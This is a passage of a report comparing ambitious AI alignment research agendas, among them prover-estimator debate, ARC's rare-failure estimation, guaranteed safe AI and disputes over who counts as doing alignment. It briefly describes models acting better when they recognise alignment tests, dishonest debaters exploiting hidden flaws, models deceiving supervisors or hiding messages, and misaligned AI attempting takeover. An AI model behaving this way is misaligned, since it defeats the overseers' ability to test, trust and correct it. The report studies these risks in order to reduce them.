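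The specification may be harder still. Engineers can define safety for a whole self-driving car even if they can't define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. It is much less clear how to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. The specification could forbid only advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then someone has to find out what it believes. The highest specification on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale captures everything humans might want in every context. This is close to ambitious value learning, which Shah thought was probably the wrong aim.

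ARIA, where Dalrymple was a programme director, conceded that formally verifying fully general AI may be impossible. It hoped instead to use such AI to help write specifications and find certifiable solutions for particular tasks. This aim fits ARIA's later move towards verified software.

### A priori confidence and the example of debate

Resolution, the non-profit with the $160 million grant, is looking for a priori confidence that a superintelligent system will be aligned, meaning confidence that is justified before anyone trains the system. Its founders think the AI companies are unlikely to provide this, because their methods are mostly reactive and give little insight into when they will fail. In *Import AI 461*, Clark considers the reactive approach roughly fine for today's systems, whose failures people can observe and fix, but a gamble once AI systems build large parts of their successors.

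The founders would accept several kinds of grounds, from a better scientific understanding of deep learning to asymptotic guarantees. An asymptotic guarantee is an assurance that a training method converges to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour if quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Researchers have proved such guarantees for some learning algorithms, but not for neural networks.

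Debate is the founders' example of a training method that might one day have such a guarantee. In the recursive version, one AI debater splits a hard claim into smaller ones, the other chooses one to attack, and they repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can exploit this. Its example uses a number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so will usually attack a true one and lose.

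In the new protocol, the opponent becomes an estimator, who gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. The other debater, the prover, picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate then moves to that claim, and a person judges the last claim reached. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if the direction was right, and loses if it was wrong.

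Suppose that one of 100 smaller claims is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each a probability of 99 per cent. If the prover picks one at random and calls the estimate too low, and a person could settle that claim at once, the prover's average gain is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

The prover can't benefit from an error that nobody can locate. The estimator can give the original claim a very low probability because that claim requires all 100 to be true.

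Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a prover trained in this game will answer more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is a tolerance set in advance. The prover must be able to answer every smaller question that its argument leads to. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller answers can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρδ, so an argument with a low ρ is stable. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of the studies find this has a ρ of 4. For an argument in which every step must hold, ρ equals the number of steps.

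The theorem also assumes that training brings both players close to an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds to it. It treats the person's final judgement as the truth. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that grows slightly more than eightfold with each additional claim in a step.

To see how demanding this is, take a ρ of 4, an argument five levels deep and an ε of 1 per cent, so that the prover is right more than 95 per cent of the time. The tolerance for failures is then

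ε / ρ^(5 + 1) = 0.01 / 4,096 ≈ 0.0000024

The proof allows the prover's knowledge to fall short on only about 2.4 questions in a million, and the same limit applies to stability. Training must also bring each player within 2.4 millionths of a point of its best possible play, in a game whose final round alone can be worth up to one point. Debate may still work in practice when these conditions fail, but the theorem then gives no grounds for confidence that it will.

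The protocol errs on the side of safety. An honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover even when an argument is unstable or leads to questions nobody can answer, but some correct arguments also lose.

Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only an average over questions, so a system that is right 95 per cent of the time could still be wrong on the questions that matter most. Training might also never reach the equilibrium, and Resolution's founders write that a method like debate would then be useless. They hope that learning theory will show which equilibria real training can reach.

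The Alignment Project's list of open problems includes several more gaps. Human judges make systematic errors that debaters could learn to exploit. Pieces of evidence that look independent may all come from the same source. According to the list, most real arguments will also have at least one unstable point, though this claim was about an earlier version of the theorem.

A faulty definition of stability undermined the main result of that earlier version. A footnote in the July 2026 version credits Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun with finding and fixing the error, which shows that a published proof can give less assurance than it appears to.

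Resolution plans to prove asymptotic guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, not for neural networks themselves. It then plans to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible, even if they never strictly hold. Its founders know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed alone, and they warn that all the approaches they try could fail.

### Estimating rare failures from a network's structure

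The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on failures so rare that sampling won't reveal them. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions hold together, each of which is true for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^(−18), and observing one would take about 10^18 samples. But someone who understands the structure can estimate the probability with about three million samples by measuring each condition separately and multiplying the results.

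The saving depends entirely on getting the structure right. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Roughly, for any network there is a method that estimates its average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of compute, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. The method must be "mechanistic", meaning it works by deduction from the structure and doesn't generalise from examples. If it tried a hundred inputs and got the same output each time, that would establish the output for those hundred inputs only. In the worst case, ARC expects only to match sampling, but it hopes to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

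These explanations are for algorithms to use. Like Gao, ARC wants to account for everything a network has learned, but it has given up on people being able to read the result. It expects that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible.

So far the best results are for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons with random weights. These are simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Without running any input through the network, the algorithm starts from a mathematical description of the inputs and works out the activity layer by layer until it reaches the output. It summarizes each layer's activity using averages, correlations and some measures of how far the activity departs from a bell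 curve.

For networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the advantage was 10 to 100 times, and with eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. In a test on rare events, the algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples and estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error of less than 30 per cent. That many samples would usually have included no such events.

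These are estimates, not bounds. Wu and colleagues measured the average error over many random networks, so an estimate for one particular network could be much further off. The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which nobody has for the requests people send to a chatbot. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has opened the problem to outsiders through a contest, and later rounds will have at least $100,000 in prizes, according to its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

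Trained networks are much harder, as *AlgZoo* (January 2026) from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) shows. AlgZoo is a collection of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, the numbers set by training. In the family ARC has studied longest, each network receives a list of numbers and has to find the position of the second largest.

The smallest of the three networks ARC describes has 10 parameters, handles lists of two numbers, and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. ARC's researchers worked out how it divides the inputs into regions. In two of these regions, the network compares the numbers using coefficients that match to within about one part in 2,048. From this they calculated an error rate of one in 2π × 2,048, or roughly one in 13,000. The calculation took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

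ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand a network with 32 parameters, and they roughly matched the efficiency of sampling on it. The next network they seriously tried has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. They found a neuron that tracks the largest number so far and several others that compute related maxima, and they used the idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But they couldn't explain most of the trained network's neurons or use what they knew to estimate its accuracy well. This is a fair amount of understanding by ordinary standards, but ARC counts it as a failure. It would regard matching the efficiency of sampling on this network as a major breakthrough.

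In the summer of 2026, Christiano announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was coming back as executive director. In the comments, he said that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. One commenter replied that a private tool had already computed the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly. But the commenter's posted summary did not include the amount of compute used, and ARC's challenge is to match sampling with the same amount of compute.

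The largest AI models have trillions of parameters, billions of times more than this network. Christiano hopes to close the gap by automating the search for explanations. Training finds complicated behaviour that no person could have designed, and a similar process might find the explanation for it. He thinks such explanations very likely exist, but sees a less than 50 per cent chance that finding them is tractable. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He considers the work worthwhile because he sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

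One commenter objected that no description of a network's internals can settle whether it is aligned. They argued that whether an action counts as help, negligence or manipulation depends on what people wanted and on the situation, and those facts aren't in the network. Christiano had already partly answered this in a reply to another reader. His system would never report that a model is trying to take over, but it could be used to estimate the probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong. That probability should jump when the model starts trying to take over. He admitted that this fails if the model would also fool the investigators, and that some philosophical work remains.

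### What unfinished theory can do

Resolution's founders value even toy proofs as a second filter against false progress, and the other programmes provide some evidence that such a filter works. Wu and colleagues made two adjustments to their algorithm because their error analysis showed that both were needed. When they removed the adjustments, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider. A researcher working only with small networks might have missed this problem.

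In debate, experiments with human debaters first revealed the problem of unfindable flaws, and theorists later identified stability as the property that a debatable argument needs. The faulty theorem also shows that the theoretical filter can let a mistake through. Checking the proof by computer would have caught this one, though it couldn't show that stability is the right property to require.

Dalrymple and colleagues give bridge building as a more encouraging case. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but a deeper understanding of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Better materials presumably helped as well. Engineers relied on approximate theories, large safety margins and a lot of experience with collapsed bridges, rather than on formal proofs that covered every possible event. Of these three, AI developers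 would prefer to do without only the experience of failure.

Theory may also arrive too late. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* and consider it unclear whether methods with more robust theoretical guarantees will be ready in time. They find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they prefer methods that developers could quickly add to current training. They also assume that AI's abilities will improve without huge jumps, which would give people a chance to find mistakes along the way. Researchers can work on both approaches, as Jonah Brown-Cohen has done as a core contributor to this plan and first author of the debate theorem.

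### Assurance sought and assurance delivered

Two readers could usually agree on what kind of claim a finished result supports, but grading the result is harder. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough for people to understand, with standardised tests at level 2. But they also grade world models from 0 to 5 and specifications from 0 to 7, and give no rule for combining the three grades. The status of asymptotic guarantees is unclear even on the verifier scale. Dalrymple and colleagues accept these guarantees in their definition of guaranteed safe AI, but they write that strong guarantees require level 8 or above, and they place methods whose coverage is complete only in the limit at levels 6 and 7.

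A stronger kind of claim can also leave more risk. If a proof shows that a system never fails, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, the real risk could be as high as 1 per cent. Three million tests without a failure give a bound of one in a million on the failure rate, provided that deployment resembles the tests. People who disagree about which assumptions to trust will therefore disagree about which project offers more assurance.

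If we judge projects by the assurance they deliver, hardly any of the research in this section counts as ambitious. For the AI systems people use today, ordinary evaluations provide more assurance than any of the three programmes. ARC can explain a network with 32 parameters, and the debate theorem describes players that nobody knows how to train. This standard would also exclude the failed attempts that Braun wanted to celebrate. But if we judge projects by the assurance researchers seek, a proposal can qualify just by stating that it aims for guarantees.

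A better rule is to judge a project by the kind of claim its planned result would support if it succeeded, and by the assumptions still needed for that claim to apply to a real AI system. The claim must also be about whether the system does serious harm, since otherwise verified timetabling software would qualify. Under this rule, the debate theorem and ARC's programme count as ambitious, but a larger set of tests doesn't, though it may be useful.

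Reviewers may disagree about whether the remaining assumptions are realistic, but they can see whether there are fewer of them over time. Researchers can also set a date for judging some programmes. Christiano calls ARC's bet specific and falsifiable, and thinks that if it fails, there is a significant chance he will know within 6 to 12 months.

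## Ambition as work that would still hold for superintelligent AI

A safety method can give strong assurance for one generation of AI systems and none for a more capable one. Some researchers therefore use "ambitious", and sometimes even "alignment", only for work that would still hold for superintelligence.

In *PSA*, a short LessWrong post from 12 June 2026, Chi Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026) wrote that almost nobody was working on alignment, by which they meant making sure that superintelligent systems share human values or follow human instructions. The exceptions they listed were the Alignment Research Center (ARC), "probably" Sequent (launched the day before and now called Resolution), and some scattered people at universities or working independently.

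They classed most other safety research as indirect, including tests of what models can do, risk assessments, AI control, policy and demonstrations of danger. They thought research on understanding misalignment should perhaps count in part. They acknowledged that making current models behave well might help with "more ambitious alignment", and that many people align today's models hoping those models will help align later ones. They did not call any of this work a mistake, and neither of them works on alignment.

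They soon softened the claim. In an edit to *PSA*, they called their first title unnecessarily provocative and replaced it with "Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment". They had written the post quickly, after talking to someone who assumed that a large part of the field did such work. They now agreed that much of the remaining research, perhaps all of it, ultimately aims at the same outcome. They had also added parts of Google DeepMind to the list, along with an entry consisting of two question marks. They had no strong opinion about where to draw the line, and meant only that not much work "unarguably" tries to align superintelligence directly. This claim is far weaker because safety researchers can dispute whether almost any project meets that standard.

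### Why today's methods might stop working

AI companies train their models partly on human ratings of the models' answers. Suppose reviewers rate the programs a model writes. While the model is weaker than the reviewers, a program that looks right to them usually is right, so the ratings reward good programs. Once the model can write programs whose faults no reviewer can find, the same method rewards programs that merely look right, and the model's scores may even go up. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) that everyone working on this kind of training acknowledged the problem.

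One commenter on *PSA* suggested that people who set out to align current systems will drift towards methods that don't scale, because the easiest gains now come from methods that rely on the model being weak. The commenter wasn't sure how much to believe this.

In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky gives two reasons why tests on today's AI might mislead. In what he calls the lab mice problem, current systems are too limited to show the behaviour researchers want to study, such as deception. In the first contact problem, researchers have made human-like AI safe but then face AI with abilities far beyond any human's, which nobody has experience with. The first problem has eased since he wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise alignment tests and behaved better in them, so researchers can now study at least some of the troublesome behaviour. They can't study the second problem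 this way until a vastly superhuman system exists.

Once AI is superintelligent, it may be too late to experiment. A commenter who favours theory admitted that developing it without being able to test it is really hard and has a poor historical record. But testing an alignment method on a superintelligence requires building one, which the commenter expects would kill everybody, so they prefer theory even though they think it probably won't work.

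This argument depends on the assumption that a superintelligence aligned by methods like today's would be lethal, which many people who use those methods doubt. *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (Byrnes, 2026) describes both positions and raises objections to each. One side expects superintelligence to be ruthless unless someone makes a breakthrough in alignment. The other consists of people who work on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind today's chatbots.

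The speed of progress matters too. If AI improves slowly, each system is a rehearsal for the next. In *Superalignment*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner warned that AI might go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in less than a year. He expected descendants of current techniques to mostly work for the human-level systems, whereas the later ones would pose a fundamentally new problem. (He also expected millions of automated researchers to help solve it.)

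Even someone who thinks catastrophe fairly unlikely could accept this criterion. The a priori confidence that Resolution calls for would require principled reasons to expect good behaviour in training and tests to carry over to long tasks in the outside world, and such a person could still want those reasons before anyone builds a superintelligence.

### A few hundred people

The most detailed objection appears to come from Paul Christiano, whose research bet ARC is pursuing. A later commenter on *PSA* credits him with it. He estimated that a few hundred people do what he would call direct alignment work, "fewer than you might think but still far from 'almost nobody.'"

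He thought many techniques and lessons from work on existing models would probably stay important as AI became more powerful. He cared especially about ways of supervising capable systems, the science of how models generalise (for example, whether honesty in training carries over), mechanistic interpretability, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. He agreed that incremental improvements had received much more investment than indefinitely scalable methods, which would keep working however capable AI became. This was partly because people increasingly wanted to align slightly superhuman systems first and then "build the plane" while flying it. But he thought that saying incremental work isn't alignment would stretch the definition.

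He accepted a distinction between making systems more aligned and finding or containing misalignment, but he thought it needlessly confrontational to say that people who do the latter aren't working on alignment. If asked for the best way to work on alignment, he might even suggest building model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them.

Christiano took the criterion seriously. He thought there was a real chance that other methods would break down during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, or would never work particularly well. He also thought that machine learning researchers, policymakers and the effective altruism community all predictably underrate foundational work. He counted ARC's research among the most promising on the hard conceptual problems, but still thought it would be a huge mistake to conclude that incremental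 progress doesn't help. His support for incremental work is better evidence than the same opinion from an incremental researcher would be, because the narrow definition of ambition favours research based on his own ideas.

The two counts come largely from different answers to the question of what to include:

| Work | Nguyen and peterbarnett | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| ARC's search for indefinitely scalable methods | Direct | Direct, and among the most promising |
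| Supervision of very capable systems | Only some debate work | Direct |
| Interpretability of current models | Not on the list | Direct |
| Making current models behave well | Might help | Direct, even if it won't scale indefinitely |
| Creating and studying misaligned models | Indirect, though part of it may count | Perhaps the best way to work on alignment |

Neither side published a count that named the researchers, but both could be right. Aschenbrenner made both claims in a 2023 essay, estimating that there were about 300 alignment researchers and writing that barely anyone was attacking the core of the problem.

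A change in the field can look large or modest depending on the definition. Resolution aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff two years after its launch. If "a few hundred" means 300, that would be 13 to 27 per cent of the broad total. Resolution might well be the largest entry on the short list.

The short list also had obvious omissions. Commenters on *PSA* proposed several small organisations, often their own, as well as teams inside Anthropic and OpenAI. One asked about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and another quoted Rob Bensinger as saying that it still had a very small alignment team but mainly tried to gain more time for the problem. Adding the small groups would not bring the list near a few hundred. Adding the companies' teams might, but they mostly study current models, so whether they belong on the list again depends on the definition.

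Another commenter preferred to distinguish alignment from "meta-alignment", work that should make alignment easier later but has no concrete plan for solving it. The commenter classed Google DeepMind's pragmatic interpretability and much of the research at Anthropic and Redwood Research as meta-alignment, and said many people had quietly moved to it from alignment. This distinction describes the change better than "almost nobody" does, and outsiders can check whether an agenda includes a plan. But it would count against anyone who, like Christiano's plane builders, deliberately leaves part of the plan for later.

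### Disputed entries on the list

One critic questioned counting ARC, which pursues "an ambitious, speculative version" of interpretability, while excluding everybody who builds on existing interpretability methods. People who make a company's models more honest also learn much about supervising capable systems, even if they don't publish it. The critic suspected that any contact with leading models disqualified a researcher. Somebody replied that people who test new system prompts (the standing text a model receives before a conversation) aren't meaningfully doing that kind of work. The reply is fair but addresses only the weakest example.

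The standard ARC has set itself is a better defence of its place. On an older page about its theoretical research, ARC explains that it is dissatisfied with any algorithm if it can see a plausible way the algorithm would eventually break down. This lets its researchers reject most algorithms without building them. Most interpretability researchers don't work like this, so ARC differs from them in method as well as name. But ARC admits that it could completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models, which people who study current models are likely to find.

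Debate is harder to defend as an approach that would still work for superintelligent AI. One commenter called it clearly not indefinitely scalable and pointed out that it only produces rewards. A judge may reward a debater for every correct answer in training and still not know what the trained system will do once nobody is rewarding it. To get from good rewards to an aligned system, developers need either an assumption about what the model learns from training or another technique. Many methods for supervising current models have the same limitation, so if some debate work belongs on the list of ambitious research, there is a case for including those methods too.

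The same commenter raised a subtler problem with ARC. As the commenter understood its aims, ARC would accept a model that wants to turn the world into paperclips but never acts on it. Such a model might follow instructions perfectly without sharing human values. Nguyen and peterbarnett counted either following instructions or sharing human values as alignment, so ARC, the first name on the list, qualifies. A stricter author could exclude it by requiring shared values.

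Nguyen and peterbarnett replied in their edit that debatable cases were "kind of the point". That answer is adequate for a quick announcement but not for a headcount, which depends mostly on the debatable cases.

### Any superintelligence, or the first one

A commenter asked whether "alignment" meant methods that aim to work at any level of capability, or methods that would work for the earliest superintelligent systems, which could then develop ways to align their successors. The commenter thought the second might be much easier and would plausibly be enough, provided those systems had time to do the work.

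The first standard may be impossible to meet. *Alignment is infinite* argues that minds can keep finding new ways of thinking forever, and that each may bring problems unlike the earlier ones. No procedure fixed in advance could handle them all, so somebody would have to address each new problem with the best understanding available at the time. If this argument is right, counting only indefinitely scalable methods as ambitious would limit the term to research that can't succeed. Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* uses a less demanding standard: it describes a fairly full solution but doesn't require confidence that the solution would scale to the most intelligent AI that physics allows.

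The second standard relies on a chain of handovers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten generations of successors and that each generation passes on its alignment with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that the last generation is still aligned is

q^10

which is about 90 per cent if *q* is 0.99 and about 60 per cent if *q* is 0.95. So a method that works for the first superintelligence isn't sufficient unless the handovers are also very reliable. The assumption of independence could mislead in either direction. Later generations may be better at alignment research than earlier ones, which would raise *q*, while a generation that is secretly misaligned would have every reason to pass that on.

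Recent experience gives this approach some support. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak reported that as models became more capable, they also became more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. He did not think alignment had improved enough to match the higher stakes. The trend also covers only models well short of superintelligence, so it is evidence about the early handovers at most.

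Classifying research by the second standard requires a forecast of what the first superintelligence will be like. A good deal of work on today's models could qualify if it is a larger version of them, but less will if it is a different kind of AI. *Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk* (x-risk means existential risk) considers the latter case and finds that a surprising amount of research might transfer directly. It also suggests that well-aligned language models could help train and oversee the new kind of AI. But research that depends on quirks of current systems, such as work on the reasoning that models write out before they answer, might not transfer.

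The two standards therefore have different problems as definitions. Reviewers can apply the first without a forecast by looking for a plausible story in which the work fails, as ARC does, but almost nothing passes, and they may disagree about what is plausible. Much more work meets the second, but two reviewers who agree completely about a project can still classify it differently because they have different expectations of future AI.

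### Does theory come before engineering?

One commenter on *PSA* thought theoretical alignment was in a slump because researchers had once assumed that human-level AI would require deep insights into intelligence. In the commenter's opinion, companies have since reached human-level AI with computing power, data and a lot of trial and error. Perhaps people will develop alignment in the same way, by asking narrow questions about particular models.

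Someone involved in ARC's research, apparently Christiano again, replied that many theorists had expected this. He quoted his own suggestion from ten years earlier that "prosaic" AI, built without new ideas about how intelligence works, should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. ARC intends to apply its methods to language models, so a researcher can look for methods that scale indefinitely without assuming that a different kind of AI will be built.

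A commenter then turned to history and claimed that trial and error informed by a narrow understanding had produced every new science and every major branch of science since the eighteenth century, and that abstract theory usually came much later. Supporters cited canning, which came some 50 years before germ theory explained it, and steam engines, which came about a century before thermodynamics.

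General relativity was the first counterexample. Einstein began in 1907 from the idea that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration, and published his field equations in 1915. Physicists did not detect the gravitational waves he predicted until a century later, which shows that theory can run far ahead of experiment. But Einstein could check his theory against existing data, because astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. The opponent in the thread also called general relativity a famous exception, and estimated that 99 per cent of more than 100 branches of science began with experiment before theory, but did not list them.

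Stealth aircraft are a closer comparison because engineers had to make something that worked. A commenter suggested asking whether people could still have built a technology if either theory or experiment had been extremely expensive. The commenter thought that if experiments had been very expensive, stealth aircraft and atomic bombs could still have been built at perhaps 10 to 100 times the price, but that no realistic budget would have produced them by trial and error without theory.

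Others replied that stealth depended mainly on radar-absorbing materials. The commenter, citing the engineer Denys Overholser from memory, answered that materials reduce an aircraft's radar signature about tenfold, while shape reduces it 1,000 to 10,000 times. As a rough check, the SR-71, a large spy plane that used such materials, reportedly had the signature of a small Piper Cub, while the later F-117, with its calculated flat panels, may have reached 0.001 square metres. Exact figures for the F-117 are secret, and the two planes differ in more than shape. Overholser's team could calculate the best shape because physicists had understood radio waves for decades. Even if the commenter is right about stealth, alignment researchers have no comparable established theory to calculate from.

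The most useful example is the first nuclear reactor, the Chicago Pile. One commenter said that no developed theory of reactors existed when Enrico Fermi's team built it. Another objected that physicists already knew about control rods and the reproduction factor *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The first commenter then withdrew the claim about the Chicago Pile and made it about the experimental piles of 1939 to 1941 instead, when people knew roughly how many neutrons a fission releases but much less about impurities or control.

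After *n* generations, a chain reaction is k^n times its original size. Over 1,000 generations, a *k* of 0.99 shrinks it to about one 23,000th of its original size, while a *k* of 1.01 makes it about 21,000 times as large. Nobody could calculate *k* for a real pile from first principles, partly because it depended on trace impurities, so Fermi's team had to measure it. But they knew from theory what to measure and which value was dangerous. They built the Chicago Pile layer by layer, counted neutrons as it grew, and predicted the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself.

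This example doesn't fully support either side. The physicists needed experiments, and a modest theory let them run those experiments safely. None of the historical cases can show that alignment researchers will be able to do the same, because in all of them humanity could survive a mistake. One commenter recalled that an explosion in Alfred Nobel's laboratory killed five people. Another gave the example of canning. Someone who doesn't know about germs can see that food exposed to air decays, but might not think of boiling the can on the first try.

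To approach superintelligence as Fermi approached a chain reaction, researchers would need a quantity like *k* that they could measure on weaker systems to predict when a stronger one would become dangerous. The estimate of a model's risk that ARC hopes to produce could serve that purpose, but so far its methods work poorly on all but the smallest trained networks.

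## The criteria applied to the same research agendas

Each of the five criteria looks reasonable when applied to the projects its supporters had in mind. A fairer comparison needs a list of agendas that someone else compiled for another purpose. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* is such a list. Arb Research published it in December 2025 with funding from Coefficient Giving. It sorts about 800 links from the preceding year into some 70 agendas.

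"Shallow" is a fair description, since the team specialised in almost none of the agendas and spent about two hours on each entry. They collected more than 3,000 candidate links from preprint servers, forums, newsletters and social media, filtered them with language models, and went through the rest by hand. Ten friends in the field reviewed a draft, and then the team asked 50 technical researchers to quickly check the parts they knew best.

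Arb Research also tried to include early-stage work that outsiders find hard to evaluate, but admits that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems". This matters because Braun worried about research that has no clear milestones. If ambitious work is less legible than other work, the review will undercount it. Steven Byrnes, one of Braun's clearest examples, was missing from the 2024 edition until he pointed out the omission in the comments. The review also leaves out policy and strategy, so it doesn't cover projects that are ambitious in Ngo's political sense.

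### What the review records

A typical entry gives an agenda's theory of change (how its success would reduce risk), some of its researchers and papers, and an estimate of its full-time equivalents (FTEs). Two people who each spend half their working time on an agenda count as one FTE.

The team added three labels, which they call best guesses. The target case is how difficult alignment would have to be for the agenda to be useful. In the average case, things go fairly well. For example, models' written reasoning reflects what they are doing, and a model can't easily deceive people at its first attempt. In the worst case, models commonly seek power, hide messages in their outputs and deceive from the start. The pessimistic case lies between these two. Arb Research took the scale from Richard Ngo.

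Another label, also from Ngo, classifies the agenda's general approach as engineering, the study of behaviour, the study of the algorithms inside a model ("cognitive"), or mathematics or philosophy. The remaining label lists which of 13 standard problems the agenda could help with. The problems come from a 2023 list by David Dalrymple, who works on guaranteed safe AI.

These labels give odd results when used as criteria for ambition. By the count in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), 29 agendas address the problem that goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations, and 26 address the problem that a superintelligence could fool its supervisors. No agenda addresses the problem that plans good enough to solve alignment may be too complicated for people to check. Nearly every agenda could help with something on the list, so almost any project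 would pass a test that required only that. Ranking agendas by how many problems they address does not help either. Singular learning theory addresses one, while sparse coding, the work on sparse autoencoders that Braun used as his example of incremental research, addresses three. Chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, also addresses three.

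The mathematics label is just as unhelpful. Arb Research labels agent foundations and asymptotic guarantees "cognitive", although much of the work is definitions and proofs. Of the twelve agendas compared below, only heuristic explanations, the programme of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has mathematics in its label. A funder who used this label to search the review for mathematical work would miss Resolution's kind of research.

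### Five rules and twelve agendas

The marks in the next table are therefore this report's own judgements, not Arb Research's. They follow one rule for each criterion, adapted from the earlier sections:

1. Fundamental problem: complete success would remove one of the 13 standard problems, or a part of one that the researchers can name. Detecting or containing the resulting bad behaviour is not enough.
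2. Complete understanding: the researchers measure progress by how much of a neural network they can correctly explain.
3. Mathematics: the main results are definitions, theorems or proofs meant to give higher assurance about AI. The rule ignores what the researchers have read.
4. Higher assurance: the planned result would support a stronger claim than a test or a statistical bound about whether an AI system does serious harm.
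5. Superintelligence: the method doesn't need the AI to stay near human ability, or its thoughts to stay recognisable to people.

"Unclear" means that the rule gives no definite answer or that researchers dispute it. The review has no separate entry for singular learning theory but includes it under "learning dynamics and developmental interpretability", so its row uses the figures for that entry. The learning-theoretic agenda is Vanessa Kosoy's.

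| Agenda | Target case | FTEs | Fundamental problem | Complete understanding | Mathematics | Higher assurance | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Worst | Not given | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Heuristic explanations | Worst | 1–10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Pessimistic | 5–10 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Singular learning theory | Worst | 10–50 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
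| Learning-theoretic agenda | Worst | 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Worst | 10–100 | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reverse engineering | Worst | 100–200 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Sparse coding | Average | 50–100 | No | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Not given | 30–60 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Worst | 1–5 | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
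| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Average | 10–100 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Control | Worst | 5–50 | No | No | No | No | No |

Guaranteed-safe AI gets "unclear" for fundamental problems. One of its plans is a gatekeeper that lets only provably safe actions through, which would contain a dangerous system without making it less dangerous. But the gatekeeper needs a specification of what is safe, and writing a good one would solve part of the problem of specifying values.

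Agent foundations and brain-like AGI safety get "unclear" for assurance because both mainly concern how to design a safe system. A correct theory of how reward produces kindness would be very valuable, but people would still need a way to verify that a particular system turned out as the theory predicted. Sparse coding is also "unclear" because a list of features that leaves part of the network's activity unexplained might never provide stronger assurance than a test does.

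### Where the criteria part

Heuristic explanations is the only agenda that clearly meets all five criteria for ambitious research. Singular learning theory meets three, and it is unclear whether it meets the other two. Pragmatic interpretability, chain-of-thought monitoring and control meet none. The other seven agendas each meet at least one criterion and fail at least one.

Whether Byrnes's work on brain-like AGI safety counts as ambitious depends on the criterion. It meets the criteria of fundamental problems and superintelligence but not that of mathematics. It also doesn't meet the criterion of complete understanding, because the networks he studies are brains rather than artificial ones. Sparse coding meets only the criterion of complete understanding.

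The learning-theoretic agenda meets four criteria and fails only the one on understanding. This failure is hardly a criticism, since Kosoy wants to know what an aligned agent is, not to explain any particular network. The understanding criterion comes from a dispute within interpretability, and outside that field it mostly shows whether someone works on interpretability.

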